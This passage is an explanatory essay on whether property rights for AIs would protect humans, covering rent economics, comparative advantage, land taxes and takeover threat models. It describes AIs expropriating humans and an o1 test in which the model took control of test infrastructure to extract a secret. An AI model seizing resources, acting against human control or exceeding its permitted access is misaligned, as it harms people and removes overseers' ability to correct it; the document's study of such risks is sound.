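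Filan cited humans' treatment of pigs as evidence that the fear of being next is easy to ignore. He observed that people who expect more capable AIs could stop killing pigs to set a better example, but most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi replied that pigs cannot understand a trade or respect anyone's rights in return. He also said that most humans have never thought about how a more capable successor might treat them, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming.

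Assadi prefers to compare humans with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but Amazon does not take his ice cream. They grew up in the same system of property, and he understands enough of it to take part. Assadi thinks humans could likewise keep the property rights they understand while AIs develop more elaborate ones among themselves. The comparison leaves out the state, which is stronger than Amazon and would punish it for theft. Humans would need some AIs that were able and willing to punish other AIs for taking human property.

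### What has to be true of the AIs

An AI that could defend itself and make everything it needed could take human property without worrying about scaring off workers or trading partners. Assadi agrees that property rights would not restrain such an AI. Whether one system could take over depends partly on whether AI can improve itself explosively through better software alone. To assess this, he uses a ratio called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, while if it is below 1, progress gradually dies out.

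Assadi gives about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research, based on evidence he calls weak. But that research also benefited from more chips and more data. During a software explosion, the supply of chips would stay fixed and AIs would have to produce all new data themselves. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

Many separate AI systems might amount to very few owners. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one AI may act as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. They also think that the first AI with general human-level abilities might crowd out investment in rivals. A billion AI workers would then offer humans little protection, because they might all belong to two or three groups with nothing to fear from one another. Hanson's ems look safer for humans, because if they are copies of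 several hundred people and each clan of copies owns its own assets, several hundred groups could fear being dispossessed next.

Separate AIs could also become so good at cooperating that they no longer needed property rights to keep the peace. Assadi doubts this because bargaining can fail even between perfectly rational parties. A party may be unable to prove its strength without giving away an advantage, or to commit to keeping a promise. Some people expect AIs to solve these problems by showing each other their code, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Another proposal is a treaty bot, an AI that the parties build together to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

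Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans but still imperfectly. Imperfect coordination may not be enough to keep humans safe, since a coalition only has to agree on whom to rob and trust its members not to rob each other next. It can leave other bargaining problems unsolved. He thinks such a robbery is more likely when a powerful society meets a weak one that has never shared its legal system, as when British settlers met the Tasmanians. He hopes AIs will instead join the human economy gradually, while they are still worse than humans at some tasks.

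AIs would also have to own property. Filan had suggested in an earlier interview that such rights might secretly amount to a pause on AI development, and he asked Assadi why companies would pay to build AIs that could keep their wages. Assadi replied that companies could train AIs to hand over most of their wages willingly. Alternatively, the law could give the company a share of each AI's income.

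Filan objected that a company able to train AIs to hand over their wages could presumably train them to do anything else it wanted, including leaving humans alone, which would make property rights largely unnecessary. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to train in this way but thinks the values of later generations of AIs will drift, so property rights would protect humans once training no longer did.

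Assadi told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributes much of the remaining risk to a single AI, or a closely coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy. These are rough personal guesses about catastrophe and leave out smaller losses, so the herder could lose all her land without it counting as a catastrophe. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them. If AIs had no rights and eventually fought humans, he thinks humans might end up like the Cherokees, keeping something but less than they were due.

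### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein recommend much the same rights as Assadi, but they rely on what humans and AIs could sell to each other. They begin with current law, under which a company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. The payoffs are illustrative:

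| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AIs to face a prisoner's dilemma under current law. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans do not attack, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, AIs do better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

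A ban on deleting AIs would not reliably solve the problem. Humans could still force AIs to work for them, and AIs would accept this only if they got more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting. Humans would prefer this arrangement to ignoring AIs only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if a successful attack on a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 to divide. If it yields only 3,999, no division satisfies both sides, and they return to fighting.

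Contracts help because trade can go on indefinitely. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than 5,000, the most it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the players are very patient. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, all future exchanges together are worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. With these payoffs, trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange.

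Even patient players might fight, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to trade, leading both sides to settle on peace. In that case, law would work much like Assadi's focal point.

However, humans must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could remain valuable even if AIs did every job better, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for more valuable work. But if it was short of energy, which humans also need to live, it would do better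 to maintain the servers itself and take the energy.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose will not make humans safer if humans have nothing to offer. AIs might still want to buy land or other resources from humans, but that would give the AIs a reason for peace only until the sales were complete.

In the model, AIs therefore have no reason to keep the peace with the herder or the tenant, who have nothing that AIs want to buy. The model also treats humanity as one player, although AIs could trade with humans who own something useful and still attack the rest. Assadi's argument is stronger for the herder because her claim to her land does not depend on having customers. Salib and Goldstein's argument offers the tenant more if they are right about comparative advantage, because he would then have a wage to live on.

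### People with nothing to take

The tenant owns nothing that AIs could seize, so Assadi's argument does not help him. He could still starve even if AIs respected every property title. Secure property would also protect his landlord's right to evict him if he could not pay the rent. The family that fishes a remote shore without a deed is only slightly better off, because AIs might not recognize its customary use of the shore as property.

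An AI that expected to become obsolete might want a safety net in case its savings ran out. But it could support one that covered only AIs, just as it could support property rights that covered only AIs.

Respect for property is compatible with helping the tenant. Assadi describes property in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, and they also have high taxes and generous welfare. Owners can evidently accept large transfers that follow known rules. But somebody would still have to vote for the transfers or choose to pay them, and AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next gives them no reason to do either. Under Assadi's proposal, the wages AIs handed over would go to the companies that built them, in which the tenant has no shares.

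## The view that humans would be priced out without any theft

Suppose a tenant pays $500 a month for a flat, and an AI company offers his landlord $5,000 a month to house servers there. When the lease ends, the landlord raises the rent to match. The tenant can't pay, so he moves to a cheaper town and lives on his savings. Farmers near the town have begun renting their fields to solar power companies, so food costs more. He runs out of money within a year, though nobody has broken a contract or stolen from him.

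Economists call harm that reaches people only through prices a pecuniary externality, and courts do not normally award compensation for it. When rents rise, the landlord gains at least as much as the tenant loses, so society as a whole may be richer. Assadi's argument gives no reason to think the tenant would be protected from this.

Humans can be priced out without any hostility if they need something in fixed supply and others can pay more for it. Land is the usual example.

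### An economy with a fixed amount of land

Land can be added to the kind of equation Hanson used in 1998:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

Y is output, A technology, L labour, K capital and W land. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling every input doubles output. Epoch AI justifies this by imagining a second Earth identical to the first, which would produce as much again. But investors can only build more AIs and machines, not more land, so W stays fixed.

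In a competitive market, each input earns a share of output equal to its exponent. Let labour's share be 60 per cent, capital's 30 per cent and land's 10 per cent. AI workers substitute perfectly for humans, so L includes both, and they earn the same wage, 0.6 · Y/L. The rent on a hectare is 0.1 · Y/W.

A hypothetical island has 1,000 human workers, 1,000 hectares of land and an output of $10 million a year. Investors then multiply capital by 1,000 and add 999,000 AI workers, which multiplies labour by 1,000 too. Output rises by a factor of 1,000⁰·⁹, or about 501.

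| | At the start | Labour and capital × 1,000 | The same, with technology doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per year | $10 million | $5.01 billion | $10.02 billion |
| Yearly wage | $6,000 | $3,007 | $6,014 |
| Yearly rent per hectare | $1,000 | $501,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Land that a year's wage can rent | 6 hectares | 60 square metres | 60 square metres |

The wage halves in terms of goods, because output has grown 501-fold while the number of workers has grown 1,000-fold. Doubling A would restore it. In terms of land, the wage has fallen 1,000-fold, and better technology can't reverse that because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. The wage divided by the rent is 6 · W/L, which doesn't depend on A or K, so a worker can rent less land whenever the number of workers grows. With a million times as many workers as at the start, a year's wage would rent a patch slightly smaller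 than a sheet of A4 paper.

How much this hurts depends on land's share of the cost of the things people need. If land accounts for a tenth of the cost of food, as it does for goods in general, the 1,000-fold expansion only halves the food a wage can buy. If land accounts for half the cost, the wage buys about 32 times less. Better farming can still make up for that by growing more on each hectare, but not for a lack of somewhere to live. Building upwards can let more people live on the same land.

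The 1,000-fold fall also depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, which fixes how easily other inputs can replace land. If they could replace it twice as easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2 instead of 1), the wage would fall about 32-fold in terms of land. A tenant who spends a quarter of his income on land would still have to use much less land to survive.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, questions whether cheaper production must raise the price of scarce things. In Song's model, people consume some of a basic resource directly, use the rest to make an automated good, and compete for a good in fixed supply, such as land. Rents rise only when total spending on the automated good falls. Suppose automation halves the cost of each unit. If people then buy one and a half times as many units, they spend a quarter less on the automated good, have more left to bid for land,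 and push rents up. If they buy three times as many, they spend 50% more and rents fall.

This is a useful correction to the idea that abundance always makes land expensive, but it is weak evidence about a fast economy. The paper is a preprint that discloses extensive use of AI tools for its algebra and still calls for a final check of the proofs by hand. More importantly, the model keeps the number of buyers fixed, whereas rents on the island rise because 999,000 new workers all need somewhere to run.

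### How far wages could fall

Epoch AI bases its warning about wages after artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a similar equation. It considers the near and distant future separately.

In the near term, the scarce input might be ordinary capital. AGIs could multiply as fast as factories make chips, and the world's computing power already doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be a huge task. On the island, if labour grew 1,000-fold while capital grew only tenfold, the wage would drop to about an eighth of what it was, and technology would have to become eight times as productive to restore it. Epoch AI thinks such progress is plausible, since AGIs would also do research and help build infrastructure. Wages might therefore hold steady or even rise for many years. Regulation, customers who prefer human workers and reluctance to trust AGIs with management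 could also support wages.

Epoch AI is more pessimistic about the long run because it expects technological progress to slow eventually. Even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the population of AGIs can go on growing while land and energy stay fixed, and wages fall. Conditions were similar in the centuries before industry, which NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes as a time when land was the critical bottleneck and human labour could be reproduced.

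But in those centuries wages had a floor. When they fell too low, workers died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. If AGIs can do every job, the deaths of human workers no longer make labour scarce. The floor becomes the cost of keeping an AGI running, which Epoch AI expects to be less than the cost of keeping a human alive. Humans might then not earn enough to outbid AGIs for land that could either grow food or hold computers.

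Epoch AI puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence before 2045 at roughly one in three, and before 2125 at roughly two in three. It says both figures are guesses.

An economist at Yale, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gets a much milder result from a model without fixed land. Output depends on human skill and computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Once AI does all the work on which growth depends, a worker who competes with it earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her. For example, if replacing a nurse takes 100 units of computing power and each unit could produce $500 a year elsewhere, she earns $50,000. Making more computers doesn't reduce this wage, and average wages end up higher than before AGI. Labour's share of total income still goes to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of nurses does not. (Restrepo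 sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company.)

Restrepo's model and Epoch AI's long-run argument are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about scarcity. Restrepo treats energy as part of computing power and assumes both will keep growing. If energy or land runs short, each extra unit of computing power adds less to output, and the nurse's wage falls. Her wage also depends on how efficient the machines become. Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed to replace a worker eventually settles at a fixed amount. If engineers cut that amount from 100 units to one before it settles, the nurse would earn $500.

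A worker whose wage stayed at $50,000 might still lose her home. Total income would keep growing, and if rents grew with it, others would eventually outbid her for it. So the disagreement about wages matters less to whether people are priced out than it first appears.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

The accountant in Salib and Goldstein's example had a comparative advantage in tax returns because he gave up less by preparing one than the lawyer would have. Such an advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage, though people often conclude from it that humans will always have work, since they can't be worse than AIs at everything in this relative sense.

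Suppose a robot can pack 1,000 boxes or clean 100 rooms in a day, while a man can pack 10 boxes or clean 5 rooms. The robot is better at both jobs, but it packs 10 fewer boxes for every room it cleans, while the man packs only 2 fewer. The man therefore has a comparative advantage in cleaning.

Now suppose the robot costs $2 a day to run, including its hardware, power and space. Competition between robot owners drives the price of cleaning a room down to 2 cents and the price of packing a box down to a fifth of a cent. The man can earn 10 cents a day by cleaning or 2 cents by packing. His comparative advantage is in cleaning, which pays him five times as much as packing, but he still can't buy lunch with 10 cents. If it costs an employer more than 10 cents a day to supervise him, he may not even get the cleaning job.

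A human cleaner can't hold out for higher pay, because the robots can clean the rooms themselves. Restrepo points out that David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. When a very large country trades with a tiny one, as an economy full of AIs would with humans, the large country may make both goods and so set their relative price.

If the robot cost $2,000 a day, the same man would earn $100 a day, so human wages could be comfortable as long as AI labour is expensive. Expensive land would not help him much, though, even if it also made robots expensive. If the robot's only cost were the rent on 2 square metres of floor, his wage would be 5 per cent of that rent, enough to rent a tenth of a square metre.

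*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise finds "no iron law of economics" that ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above some threshold. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, on the same forum, is more optimistic about human wages, citing history, rising productivity and demand for things humans make. Yet it accepts that its conclusion is "not a mathematical deduction", and a reader's objection that guaranteed work might not pay enough to eat meets with agreement.

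### The draft horse

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labour stopped paying for their keep. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, an economist at a 2017 conference on AI observed that the stirrup and the railway both increased the number of horses. Stirrups made horses more useful, and railways increased their number despite replacing them on long journeys. The number fell after the car arrived. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1918, and about 3 million by 1960.

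Horses in 1960 could pull carts as well as earlier horses had, and may even have had a comparative advantage in it, but a truck could do the same work for less than the price of hay and stabling. The land that grew hay could also grow something else. People still keep horses for riding and racing, but far fewer than before. Similarly, humans might keep some jobs in entertainment or companionship, but not nearly enough to support everybody.

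*AGI will not make labor worthless* offers three reasons why humans would do better than horses did. The first is that engines replaced horses almost perfectly, whereas AIs and humans will remain different kinds of worker. This is a reason to doubt that AI will be able to do every job, but it doesn't help humans if AI can. The second is that humans, unlike horses, become more productive by using new technology and capital. That has been true for the past two centuries, but AIs can use tools too, and would probably get more out of them. The third is that humans will own the AIs and spend their gains on things that humans can produce. This spending might support many singers and waiters, if the owners prefer humans in those jobs.

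The comparison between humans and horses fails most clearly over property and politics. Horses owned nothing, but if they had owned the farms they worked on and some shares in Ford, the car would have made them rich. They also could not vote, and their owners decided whether to breed them, feed them or send them to slaughter, whereas humans in a democracy can demand a share of what machines produce.

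The woman with shares is therefore very unlike a horse. The tenant is more like one, since he has no property and his labour has lost its value. But he still has a vote, which is worth something as long as humans control the government or AIs count human votes for more than Hanson's 0.1 per cent.

### What the herder needs in order to stay

The herder is in a different position from the horse because she can feed herself without selling anyone her labour. Whether she can stay on her land depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the yearly cost of everything she needs at market prices, *s* the fraction of those needs that her land supplies directly, *T* the tax she owes in cash, and *y* her cash income. She can stay if

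y ≥ (1 − s) · p + T

The tenant has no land, so *s* and *T* are both zero and the condition becomes y ≥ p. His income has to grow at least as fast as the price of necessities, or he will eventually be unable to afford them, unless he starts with a large margin and prices stop rising in time. A herder whose land supplies everything she needs and who owes no tax needs no income, so price rises in the fast economy would not affect her, however large they were.

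Few herders are that self-sufficient. Suppose her needs would cost $1,000 a year at market prices and the land supplies 90 per cent of them. She then needs $100 a year for medicine, tools and fuel. The fast economy might help her by making medicine and tools very cheap. But if she sells her wool to townspeople like the tenant, she could lose her income because they have been priced out.

The fraction *s* can fall even if no one enters her land. If a company upstream legally buys the rights to the river and diverts the water to cool its computers, her pasture dries out and she has to buy fodder. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to support people after automation, warns that two parallel economies on a finite planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. The risk would be smaller if the AI economy operated in space. On Earth,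 the herder is safe from prices only while the fast economy has no use for her land or anything that keeps it fertile.

### How an ordinary land tax can force a sale

Cash taxes threaten people who live outside the cash economy, even when every owner pays the same rate. Suppose the government takes 20 per cent of the rental value of all land each year. A herder whose pasture has a rental value of $1,000 owes $200. She earns $1,000 a year from her animals and spends $100 on supplies, so she can pay the tax.

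A power company then discovers that her valley is a good place for solar panels, and the rental value of her land rises to $1 million. The tax office assesses land by what its most profitable use would bring in, as is common for land value taxes. She now owes $200,000 a year. Her animals are no more productive than before, so she has to sell or rent out most of the land unless the law allows her to defer the tax.

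This need not be a disaster. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and no further growth expected, a buyer would pay $16 million for her land, the present value of the $800,000 a year in rent left after tax. She loses her home and her way of life, but she is among those who gain financially, and she can buy another pasture, if there is one, and live on the remaining money.

She does much worse under a heavier tax. Many economists like land taxes because they don't discourage production, since the supply of land is fixed. A government that took 95 per cent of rental value would charge her $950,000 a year. A buyer would keep only $50,000 a year, so the land would sell for $1 million. At 100 per cent it would sell for nothing. She would have to leave with no compensation, even though the government had charged everyone the same rate and had not aimed the tax at humans. The government could return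 the revenue to citizens, but she would then depend on that transfer instead of the land.

Under a 20 per cent tax on land value, she owes nothing while her land is worthless. A flat charge of $1,000 a year on every holding would be worse, because she has only $900 left after buying supplies and nobody would buy the land from her.

Fast-rising rents would leave her little time to adjust. She can afford a tax of $900, which corresponds to a rental value of $4,500. If rents near her began doubling every month, the rental value would pass $4,500 in a little over two months, quite possibly between one yearly bill and the next.

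### Would shares and scarce assets keep pace?

Optimists reply that nobody has to rely on wages or worthless land, because anyone can buy a broad fund of shares, or something scarce such as gold, and its value should rise with the economy. This works fairly well on the island. Capital always earns 30 per cent of output and land 10 per cent, so income from capital grows 501-fold, as fast as rents. An investor who reinvests as much as the average investor could rent the same amount of land as before.

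The reply is weaker for people who live off a small holding. The woman in the earlier example, with $10,000 in shares, grew rich in a year because her costs stayed at $2,000 a month. Suppose instead that $500 of those costs is rent and doubles every month with the economy, so that she pays $1,000 at the end of the first month and $2,000 at the end of the second. Her shares double too, so they never gain on the rent, and each month's payment uses up $500 of her original $10,000. Her other costs stay constant while her shares grow, so in total they use up at most $1,500 of the original sum. The money lasts 17 months. To cover these costs for fifty years, she would have to start with $301,500.

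She can avoid being priced out by buying a home before prices rise. At the end of the fourth month, after paying her bills, she has about $105,500, enough for her neighbour's cottage if it still costs $100,000. Without rent to pay, she can live on the remaining $5,500, because it doubles every month and her other costs do not. But if millions of other newly rich shareholders try to do the same, they will bid up the price of cottages and could price out other humans, even in places where no AI wants to build.

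Scarcity alone does not make an asset a safe investment either. Song shows that the owners of a fixed stock of computers can earn almost nothing from them if better technology lets each computer do much more work and demand does not keep up. The income lasts only if computing capacity stays a bottleneck. Someone who buys gold is similarly betting that the fast economy will still use gold, or that the people who own that economy will still want it.

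Many people could not follow the optimists' advice to invest. A pensioner on a fixed income falls behind as soon as rents rise. A herder can't exchange her pasture for shares while nobody wants the pasture. A tenant with no savings to invest gains nothing from a fund, even one that doubles every month.

In Song's model, once spending on automated goods has settled, the share of the fixed good that each person uses is a weighted average of the share they own and their share of all purchasing power, excluding income from the fixed good. If the fixed good is land and the weights are equal, someone who owns 1 per cent of the land and almost nothing else uses half of their land and rents out the other half to pay for everything else. Someone with no land and no other purchasing power gets none, however cheap automated goods become.

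## The view that humans would be expropriated by force or by law

In the scenarios so far, AIs and their owners mostly obey the law, and the law stays roughly as it is now. People who expect expropriation doubt this. Some think a powerful enough AI would take whatever it could use. Others think humans would gradually lose their influence over governments, which would then change property law at humans' expense.

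### An AI with nobody to fear

Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain an AI that could defend itself and make everything it needed, but he thinks such an AI is unlikely. Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take the possibility much more seriously. (The term p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similar catastrophe.)

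Some writers give two reasons to expect an AI takeover, in which AIs make the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere, once AI is better than humans at all economically valuable work. First, a company that waits for a person to approve each decision is slower than a rival that lets its AIs decide, so people hand over control to cut costs and keep their customers. Second, almost any open-ended goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with the goal of making paperclips needs energy and metal, and so does one with the goal of building telescopes. Either could end up competing with humans for electricity even if it didn't dislike them.

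Bostrom also considered a world with many digital minds, in which humans who own capital could become very rich even as wages collapsed. This would happen only if the minds respected human property. He warned that such a world might not stay divided among many independent minds, because copies with the same goal could act together and outgrow the rest. Growiec and Prettner expect something similar. Because an AI can run copies of itself on all the hardware it controls, a small lead in ability could grow until one AI dominated the others. They think humans would do badly even if several AIs kept one another in check.

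A single dominant AI has no other owners to frighten, so it would seize any holding worth more than the direct cost of taking it. A coalition whose members trust one another completely would do the same.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes how expropriation might follow a peaceful period. While AIs respect property, both humans and AIs build up capital, but humans' share shrinks towards nothing. If AIs then stopped respecting property, they could set human incomes at any level, including zero.

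Growiec and Prettner decline to predict how likely a catastrophe is. Their illustrative assumptions produce probabilities from 0.01 to 95 per cent. Their mathematical model begins at the moment of takeover, so it covers what an AI would do with complete control but not whether any AI would get it.

### Why a tiny share is no protection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputes some people's expectation that an all-powerful AI would leave humans alone because the solar system is so large that it would hardly notice what they use. Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, less than one part in two billion. To leave a gap for that light, the AIs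 would have to give up the same fraction of their income.

The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault could easily give $77 to a stranger, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it. Humans couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of pleasure from the biscuit, he won't pay that much when he can buy the same one elsewhere for less.

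A small holding is unsafe because a potential taker compares the gain from seizing it with the cost, regardless of how much the taker already owns. Suppose an AI owns a million solar farms and a village owns one. Taking the village's farm would raise the AI's output by only a millionth, but if the seizure costs a thousandth of what the farm is worth, the AI gets back a thousand times what it spends. The return would be the same for an AI that owned ten farms.

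Humans would not be safer because rich owners usually care less about each extra dollar. As the AI grew richer, it might care less about gaining one more farm, but it would care proportionally less about the cost of taking it too.

The herder's land is worth so little to the fast economy that even slight difficulty in taking it would deter a thief. But taking it may be even less trouble than that, or less trouble than leaving it alone, which weakens her protection. If machines are covering a whole region with solar panels, for example, going around her pasture may take more work than building over it.

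Growiec and Prettner express the same idea as an optimisation problem. Humans need two kinds of goods, C₁ and C₂, but the AI values only C₁. It chooses how much of each to provide over time so as to

maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₁) dt, subject to K̇ = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

Here u(C₁) is the value the AI places on the first kind of good, and ρ is the rate at which it discounts the future. The economy produces Y. Output left over after providing both goods and replacing worn-out capital, δK, is added to the capital stock, which grows at the rate K̇. Each unit of C₂ takes output away from C₁ or new capital and contributes nothing to the AI's goal. The AI therefore provides as little C₂ as it can, normally none, even when it is very rich and C₂ takes very little output to provide. Growiec and Prettner's examples of C₂ include fresh water, oxygen and a bearable air temperature.

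In a variant of the model, the AI can't yet produce C₁ without also producing C₂, and humans survive until it invents a way to produce C₁ alone. Years of good treatment might end with that discovery, so a peaceful start would be weak evidence that humans were safe.

Owning no property would not protect the tenant from such an AI either, because he still needs air, floor space and food grown in sunlight, all of which the AI could use for other things.

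The sunlight argument could apply long before anyone can surround the Sun, because a fast economy could run short of energy on Earth. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If this doubled every month along with output, it would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 13 months. With a doubling time of 18 months, it would take about 20 years. Energy use might grow much more slowly than output. If it didn't, a fast economy would have little time to develop alternatives in space.

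### Would an AI want everything?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI that always wants more resources. One could imagine superintelligences that are each content with a few gigawatts. He replies that AI companies would keep building more ambitious ones, because if OpenAI built an AI that retired to the woods with one solar panel, the company would regard it as a failure and build another.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a hacking test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to break into a program and find a secret text, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found that it could control the software that ran the test programs, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to reveal the secret. Yudkowsky thinks training AIs to solve hard problems also trains this kind of persistence. He adds that a lazy AI might build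 an AI that isn't lazy if that was the easiest way to get something done.

However, an AI can persist at a task without seeking unlimited resources. In the test, o1 needed only one piece of text to complete its task, and a second copy would have been no use. Yudkowsky answers that training would give an AI many different goals, and that it could probably always serve at least one of them a little better with a little more energy. That is a conjecture about future AIs, and o1's behaviour does little to confirm it.

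The hacking test is also not good evidence against Assadi, because he expects AIs to respect property when they have their own to lose, and o1 owned nothing.

### Would slight concern for humans be enough?

Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to AIs that care nothing for humans. A reader of his LessWrong essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agreed that such AIs would not spare humans. But one can accept this and still expect humans to survive, because sparing them would take so few of an AI's resources that it would need to care only slightly.

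Suppose an AI would give up one billionth of its income to keep humans alive. That is more than twice what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. Keeping only the humans alive would take far less energy. Yudkowsky himself notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

If there were many AIs and they respected one another's property, most of them would not need to care about humans for humans to be left alone. An AI that did care and owned a millionth of the Sun's output could buy the share that reaches Earth for less than 0.05 per cent of its wealth, provided the others sold at the going rate.

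Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to save humans could do so with a small share of its resources. In his view, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI wants to, and very little on the size of the solar system. He thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about humans, and that it is unlikely to do so by chance. Similarly, the billionaire Bernard Arnault could afford about two billion different things at $77 each, but vastly more things cost $77, so he would probably never buy any particular one.

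Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for helping people, so an AI is much more likely to care about humans than about most other things. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that an AI would care about humans a little. Even if it did, it might not care about them in a way they would like.

An AI that cares only slightly about humans will look for a way to satisfy that concern using few resources. It might keep a few thousand people in a reserve and use the rest of the planet for something else. Or it might value only some of what humans need, like the AI in Growiec and Prettner's model, and provide plenty of food but no clean air. Neither arrangement would protect the herder's claim to her valley.

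Even an AI that wanted humans to flourish could treat individuals differently depending on how it added up their welfare. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that maximises average welfare and is indifferent to how consumption is distributed. It might also want a smaller population, which they say could lead to anything from birth control to killing. They also describe an AI that cares only about the worst-off person and moves resources from rich to poor until everyone has the same amount. That second AI would expropriate the woman with shares and give much of her wealth to people like the tenant. He would be better off under it than under an AI that respected every property right and gave him nothing.

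### How humans could lose political weight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to seize it. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. At present, a government that let its citizens starve would lose most of its workforce and much of its tax revenue. In the United States, workers' pay equals about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent.

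If AIs did all the work, a government could raise its revenue by taxing AI companies. It would then lose little revenue by neglecting citizens, but a great deal if it drove the companies away. The companies could use their wealth to influence the law in their favour, which could make them wealthier still. Citizens could still vote, but they could no longer threaten to strike, and AI might give the state more power to shape their beliefs.

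Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government served by AIs could neglect humans indefinitely without collapsing. They acknowledge that past governments seized property and murdered their own citizens. But those governments still depended on people, and societies that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

They distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which humans grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which humans can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is thriving. The woman with shares could be relatively disempowered for many years before she was in any danger. The tenant, who depends on a government payment, would be absolutely disempowered as soon as it stopped.

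*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. But if governments began neglecting most of their citizens while people still ran some of the power stations and chip factories, strikes or unrest could halt the progress that was making people unnecessary. The scenarios are more convincing if humans notice their loss of influence only after AIs can run everything.

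They might notice and not object. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discusses how property rights could erode, how the pursuit of growth shapes culture, and why making AI serve humanity might become unpopular. These cultural changes could easily contribute to the erosion of property rights. A society that admires growth might see the herder's valley as a privilege that deprives everyone else of electricity, and lawmakers who cancelled her title could sincerely call it a reform.

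### Dilution, managers and taxes

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on LessWrong, compares human owners of capital with the European landowning aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled the political system. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, even in many countries where the change was peaceful.

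One reason was that the valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways. Aristocrats could in principle have sold their land and invested in the new industries, but it was hard to know which firms would succeed. Modern index funds, which buy shares in many companies, only partly solve this problem. They mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth during upheaval comes from new ones that outsiders can't easily invest in.

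Human owners would therefore miss out on some of the growth, which AIs that could own property would collect and reinvest. For example, suppose humans initially own an economy that doubles every month, but half of the gain on their capital goes to AIs. Human holdings then grow by 50 per cent a month. After a year, humans are about 130 times as rich but own 3 per cent of the economy. Even if only 1 per cent of the gain went to AIs, humans' share would halve in less than 12 years.

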